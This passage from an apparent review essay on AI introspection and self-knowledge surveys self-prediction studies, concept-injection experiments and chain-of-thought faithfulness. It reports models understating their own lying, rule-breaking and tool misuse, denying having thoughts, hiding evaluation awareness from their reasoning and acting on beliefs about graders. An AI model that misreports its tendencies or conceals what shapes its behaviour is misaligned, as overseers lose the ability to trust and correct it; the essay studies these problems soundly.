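When the answer was shown, Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Without the answer, Qwen's lead nearly disappeared, but Llama still predicted its own results no better than Qwen did. Qwen predicted its own results slightly better than Llama predicted them. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out Qwen's general superiority and leaves a self-prediction advantage of just over 0.01, which could easily be chance.

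Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which is less informative here. With the answer removed, Llama's forecasts about itself were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's about Llama were 78.2% accurate. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a forecaster that always predicted a correct answer would have done as well.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, was also trained on the results of eight models, including its own, with the answers shown. It became better at judging its own answers than a copy trained only on its own results, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It had eight times as many examples, but most were about other models, so much of what it needed to know about itself was also true of them.

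Different models tend to get the same questions wrong, which could hide a small amount of self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If Llama's activations contain signs that Llama will fail a question, those signs will usually predict Qwen's failure too.

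Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. They then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better than the best probes on other models on factual questions, but had no advantage on maths questions.

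This selection puts the outside probes at a disadvantage, because signs of the other model's success predict the wrong result on these questions. But the same selection produced no gap in maths, so it doesn't always create one. A model's activations probably contain some information that other models' activations lack about which facts it will recall. However, the probes read that information directly, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could report it.

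### Describing oneself or AI in general

People often want to know how a model behaves across many situations, such as how readily it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about their own tendencies of this kind with their measured behaviour. Its nine evaluations covered matters such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The study covers nine distinct models, listed as twelve because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each tested a second time with reasoning turned on.

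In one evaluation, a model has to predict how often it will give up a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Given only a description of the situation, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. It scored zero because its predictions were the same for subjects in which it often gave in and subjects in which it rarely did.

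The average correlations over all models and evaluations were low:

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record | 0.28 |
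| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | The exact test items | 0.35 |

The questions about "capable AI agents in general" are a control, since they keep the information the same and change only the subject. If a model had useful knowledge of its own tendencies, asking about AI agents in general should have made its predictions of its own behaviour worse. With the exact test items, it didn't. The difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is too small to show that the general question works better, but it gives no sign that the model uses any extra knowledge when asked about itself.

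The 0.35 looks worse than it is, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, checking each model's answers about itself against its own behaviour and against that of every other model. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so a model's answers about itself described other models almost as well as they described the model itself.

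This result would mean little if all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

The share of the reliable variation that is specific to one model is 1 − (r ÷ c)². Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation any prediction could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 0.56, or a little over half.

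The share was only about 0.04 for which academic subjects models find hard, so they had almost nothing distinctive to know about themselves there. It was as high as 0.97 for whether they broke the rules as an airline's customer service agent, but the final test of that evaluation had only seven conditions. The models also saw only the start of each conversation when they made their predictions, so their failure there may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee a long exchange. The evidence on giving in to pressure is better, because there was a moderate amount to know and the whole situation fits in a short prompt. The general question still did slightly better in that case (0.43 to 0.37).

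Self-reports did contain a little extra information. When Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average behaviour could predict, self-reports based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. Some of this may come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear advantage over the smaller models in describing themselves, though the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest one.

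Models consistently gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models given only a description of the evaluation predicted rates for themselves that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. When asked about accuracy, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons, although they had predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behaviour.

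A model might understate its faults because it doesn't know about them or because training taught it to deny them. In an evaluation of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the models denied that any named model would do so. They gave varied, more informative answers only about AI agents in general. They seem to have had relevant general knowledge that they didn't apply to any particular model. Someone who wants to know whether a model will misuse a tool would do better to ask it what AI agents tend to do, and better still to measure how a similar model behaves.

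Training a model on a record of its own behaviour has limits as a way to improve its self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the record, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they had partly learned to describe their old behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

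Explanations of a particular answer may be more informative than these general descriptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better, even when the other model was stronger. This also held for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering, so private access to earlier reasoning can't account for all of the advantage. But an explanation is also a sample of how a model approaches a problem, so it could help predict what the model will do next even if the model worked out its reasons afterwards, as an onlooker would.

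## How doubtful introspection limits these reports

A model's explanation of its answer may come from the reasoning that produced the answer, or it may be a guess that an onlooker could also make. The same doubt arises when a model writes "I don't think the user knows this". Even if models cannot observe their own states, that is a reason to distrust such a sentence only if reports about other people rely on introspection.

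### What counts as introspection

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection needs more than a correct report with the right cause. It also needs privileged access, which they define by comparison with an outsider. In a case like one they use, a nurse takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient wakes, looks at the thermometer and says he has a fever. His report is correct and the fever caused it, but he has not introspected.

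Let r be the reliability of a process and c the amount of computation it takes. A process s that gives an AI system information about its own internal states is introspection if

r(s) > r(q) for every process q available to an outsider with c(q) ≤ c(s)

The system can make mistakes and still pass, as long as an outsider with no special knowledge of the situation would make more of them using the same resources or fewer.

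Song and colleagues were replying to Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, who accept a "lightweight" kind of introspection that requires only an accurate report and a suitable causal link. Their example is a model that estimates its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. The model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

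P(word i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely words, and at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one. Comşa and Shanahan had a Gemini model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether the model's own temperature was high or low.

Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT and Gemini models, but asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence. The models judged their temperature by the style of the text, nearly always reporting a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same instruction and sentence.

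However, none of the models did better than chance, so there was no successful self-report for an outsider to match. The software also normally applies the temperature after the model calculates its scores, so the model has no internal record of it. The example shows how inference can pass for introspection, but we can learn little from it about states that a model does represent.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use a stricter test, in which nobody could work out the relevant state from the model's input and output. They had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and after each turn gave them a score from a probe on their activations. The models were told to raise the score but not what it measured. Some succeeded in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This tested control of an internal state, which may be harder than reporting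 one.

### Injected concepts

The best-known evidence that models can introspect comes from changing their activations and asking whether they notice. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to demonstrate introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** if the state were different, the report would be different too.
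- **Internality:** the state affects the report inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words.

The last condition excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because something has made the word "love" likely.

To produce a state with known content, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

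Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and place in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

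In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected anything. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only that the model had noticed an injection and named it correctly. The model's remarks about how the thought felt may be invented.

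In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that point, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how odd the word looked in context.

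### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what such results show. They begin with another kind of experiment, in which researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's activations and the model learns to predict the groups from examples. Simple classifiers given only the words, before the model had processed them in context, did as well as the model or better, so its success may not show that it knows its own activations. One task concerned conflicts between what Llama 3 70B had learned and the information in its prompt, such as the capital of France. The model predicted one set of groups with 46% accuracy, while a classifier given only pairs of names such as "France" and "Rome" reached 50%.

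That objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues argue instead that his models may have detected only that something was unusual. To test this, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject but didn't change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections at rates above chance, often reported an injected thought in this condition too.

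This first result is not very damaging, because the models could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, and the prompt had certainly interfered with them. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still chose an injection most often and scored near chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Their reports of injections were therefore not good evidence that anyone had changed their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments don't establish that models can introspect, not that models can't.

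In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), the question is whether a model that notices an injection also knows what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models:

| | Injection detected | Concept correctly named | "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 74.8% |
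| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 21.3% |

The ranges reflect differences in where the concept was injected. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, but they mostly named common, concrete things. Lederman and Mahowald also made each model say the injected word just before the question. This improved the models' ability to name the concept much more than their ability to detect the injection, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

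One control was to ask an injected model whether *another* model had received an injection. At many injection sites, it said yes as often as it did about itself, so a yes about itself at those sites is no evidence of introspection. At other sites, the model said yes about itself more often than in any control. Even there, Qwen sometimes agreed to nonsense. In one setting, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

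### How an injection reaches the answer

The strongest reply to the sceptics comes from tracing what happens inside the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, found components called gates that normally push the model to answer "No" when asked about an injection. Many other components respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates, which lets the model say "Yes". Returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

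In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector for the difference between the two concepts triggered detection both when added and when subtracted. A single push towards saying yes would not explain this, because if adding a vector triggered detection, subtracting it should not.

Training also affects what models report. Before training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, began to distinguish the two cases during preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later training may teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

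Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller models ten words and asked which one, if any, had been disturbed. On average, the models named the right word in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% by chance, but the researchers used only concepts they had selected because the models located them well. One group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a disturbance, and one or two later heads influenced which word it chose. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word.

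Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change by an internal route and doesn't merely put the change into words. This is reasonable if "introspection" is meant in a modest sense. Someone who feels a pain without knowing its cause has still noticed something about himself. But noticing a disturbance takes much less self-knowledge than knowing what one believes about Ann.

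The location of a disturbance may also be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations as it read one of nine sentences, using a change four times their typical size. Early in training, a probe could identify the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. A model that learns to report such obvious traces may still be unable to report subtler ones.

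Models trained to describe their ordinary internal states can learn to give accurate reports without reading those states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to state how strongly a single unit in their network responded to a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the unit's value, the reports often didn't reflect the change, because the models had learned to estimate the usual value from other information. Including overwritten values in the training largely fixed this, though the skill didn't carry over to units or layers left out of the training.

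The same check would be useful for reports about people. Because users who write in a certain way are usually novices, a model might say that it considers such a user a novice even if its answer treats her as an expert. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

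### From belief to report

To see how weak introspection could spoil a report about Ann, suppose that a model first forms a belief about what she knows and then reports that belief. For a yes-or-no question, let a be the chance that the belief is correct and f the chance that the report matches it. The report is correct if both steps go right or both go wrong. If errors in the two steps are independent,

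P(report correct) = af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

If a model's beliefs are accurate 90% of the time and it reports them faithfully 70% of the time, its yes-or-no answers are right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it reports them faithfully only 50% of the time, that probability falls to 0.5, however accurate its beliefs are.

The errors may not be independent. With the same two figures, the report could be right anywhere from 60% to 80% of the time. It would be right 60% of the time if every misreport replaced a correct belief, and 80% if the misreports included all the model's mistaken beliefs. The model might misreport those beliefs, for instance, by giving a sensible default answer whenever it was confused about Ann.

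The formula is correct, but Claude Opus 4.1's 20% success with injected concepts is not an estimate of f, because a model asked whether Ann knows the closing time has to use its information about Ann but doesn't have to examine its own belief about her. Similarly, someone asked whether it is raining can look out of the window without examining his own beliefs. Some philosophers think that people answer even "Do you believe it is raining?" in this way.

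Weak introspection does not by itself make a model's reports about others unreliable. In Ackerman's game, models judged a teammate's knowledge well but their own badly. The habit of correcting users and the tendency to use hidden facts in dialogue can both make what a model says differ from what it has worked out, but neither is a failure of introspection.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) measured a gap between what a model has learned about someone and what it can report about them. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for fictional characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa, according to hidden preferences on features like noise and price. They then asked it to state those preferences as numbers.

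| | Match between choices and the hidden preferences | Match between choices and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so they can't be used directly in the formula. Early in training, the model chose well for Gregor but could not describe what he wanted. Its descriptions later became much better, although it had trained only on the choices. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well but never described the preferences accurately.

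Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. A measure like this could help identify trustworthy reports when nobody can check their content. But so far it has worked only on models trained for this purpose, and it concerns characters' preferences rather than their knowledge.

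Where ground truth exists, researchers can score a model's reports without settling whether it introspects. FANToM and similar tests do this by measuring the whole path from story to answer. The score is enough for deciding whether to rely on the answer, but it doesn't show which step failed, because a = 0.9 and f = 0.7 give the same 0.66 as a = 0.7 and f = 0.9. Anyone trying to improve the model needs to know which step failed, since better information about Ann helps only if the beliefs are at fault.

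### Where introspection does matter

Sometimes nobody can check a model's answer. A lawyer might give a model some letters and ask whether a woman who has since died knew about a debt. The model's record on similar questions with known answers is still the best guide. Introspection would help if it could show whether the model had found evidence in these letters or was guessing. A model that invents a plausible reason for its conclusion would mislead the lawyer about whether it had found evidence, so the lawyer should ask for the supporting passages and read them.

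Introspection matters more when the question is what the model believes about its observers. A developer who asks "Do you think anyone is reading this?" may want to know what the model believes, because that belief could affect how it behaves. The server's records can show whether anyone is reading, but not what the model believes. The model's answer to this question is right if it matches its belief, even if the belief is false.

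A denial is especially weak evidence. Suppose half of all trials include an injection and a model detects 10.8% of injections with no false alarms, as Gemma did before the change to its refusals. A "yes" then makes an injection certain, but a "no" only lowers its probability from 50% to 47%. Beliefs about observers may be easier or harder to report than injected concepts, but a model that has learned to deny having thoughts could also deny having these beliefs.

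A state can also affect behaviour without appearing in reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) put a model into an artificial "pain state". The state changed the model's behaviour and could be read from its activations where its answer formed, and after training the model could name it without error. Yet however the model was asked, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

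Researchers could test reports about observers in a similar way. They could use invented documents to make one copy of a model believe that staff read every conversation and another that nobody does, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. They would then ask both copies whether anyone was reading and compare how they behaved. If the copies behaved differently but gave the same answer, their answers would not reliably reflect the beliefs that affected their behaviour.

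Introspection can also matter when the question is what other people know about the model itself. A model's claim that its developers know it cheats can be true only if it does cheat. Without a published audit, the model has to rely on what it can tell about its own tendencies, and *Strangers to Themselves* found such self-descriptions to be poor. Weak introspection then makes the model's belief less accurate, which lowers a, and even a perfectly faithful report of that belief would contain the error.

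### Simulating others or interpreting oneself

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people's knowledge of themselves relates to their knowledge of others. Alvin Goldman holds that we understand other people largely by simulating them. To judge what Ann will think when she finds the shop shut, I imagine being in her position, see what I would think, and attribute that to her. Alison Gopnik and Peter Carruthers argue, in different ways, that we know our own minds by the same kind of inference we use on other people. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, sums up Carruthers's view as interpretation turned inward.

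If models worked as Goldman describes, weak introspection would be a serious problem for their reports about others. A model would have to identify the result of each simulation before attributing it to Ann, so it would pass on to her any mistake it made about itself. It would also tend to attribute its own knowledge to her unless it removed that knowledge from the simulation. Even with perfect introspection, what a model itself knows would be a poor guide to what a ten-year-old reader knows.

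Some evidence fits this account. Models asked to play schoolchildren answer far too well, and Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own answers by simulating them. But Ackerman's results are harder to explain this way, because simulation should not make a teammate easier to judge than oneself. A defender of simulation could reply that the model need not put the result of a simulation into words, so it could use simulation to predict Ann even if it could not report its own state.

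If Gopnik and Carruthers are right, we should expect weak introspection, and it need not affect reports about others. A model would judge both Ann and itself from evidence and general knowledge, and either judgement would be as good as the evidence. This fits the finding that models often describe themselves about as well as an outsider could. A model's statement about its beliefs about its evaluators would also be an interpretation, so another reader with the same transcript might identify those beliefs just as well.

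Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection, which holds that people often invent plausible explanations for their own behaviour. A model that correctly detects a disturbance and then guesses "apple" does something similar. Singh and colleagues accept that self-knowledge by inference is easier to achieve, but they criticise the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states.

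None of these theories was designed for language models, which might use simulation for some questions and inference for others. The inference view fits more of the present evidence and is more reassuring about models' reports on other people. But it gives no reason to trust what models say about their own beliefs when nothing in the text reflects those beliefs.

### The chain of thought as evidence

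A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be part of that reasoning, because the model reads its earlier words as it continues. If the model writes "the user hasn't heard about the delay", that line may be why its answer mentions the delay. A later report of the same thought would fail Lindsey's internality condition, since the model could have copied it from the chain of thought. A person checking the model's work doesn't need that report, because they can read the chain of thought themselves.

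The notes may be incomplete or may not describe what led to the answer. Tang and colleagues, citing research from 2023 to 2025, say that long chains of reasoning do not always match a model's internal decision process. Omission seems to be a particular problem, since models usually didn't mention the later knowledge that improved their forecasts or the evaluation awareness that showed in their activations.

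What a model writes about its reasons does carry some information, though any particular line may be inaccurate. In one case, o3's chain of thought cited a belief about its grader that did affect its behaviour, and models' explanations of their answers can help predict what they will do.

A model's remark about what someone knows is therefore better evidence than its silence. If a model writes that its evaluator can see the log files, it has at least represented that possibility. But even a remark can be hard to interpret, as o3's loose use of the name "Redwood" showed.

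Researchers can test whether a line affects the model's answer by changing it and letting the model continue. In the example of the delay, they would replace "the user hasn't heard about the delay" with "the user already knows about the delay". If the model still explained the delay in full, the line probably had little effect on its answer. If it left the explanation out, the line had influenced the answer, though other beliefs about the user that don't appear in the text might have influenced it too.
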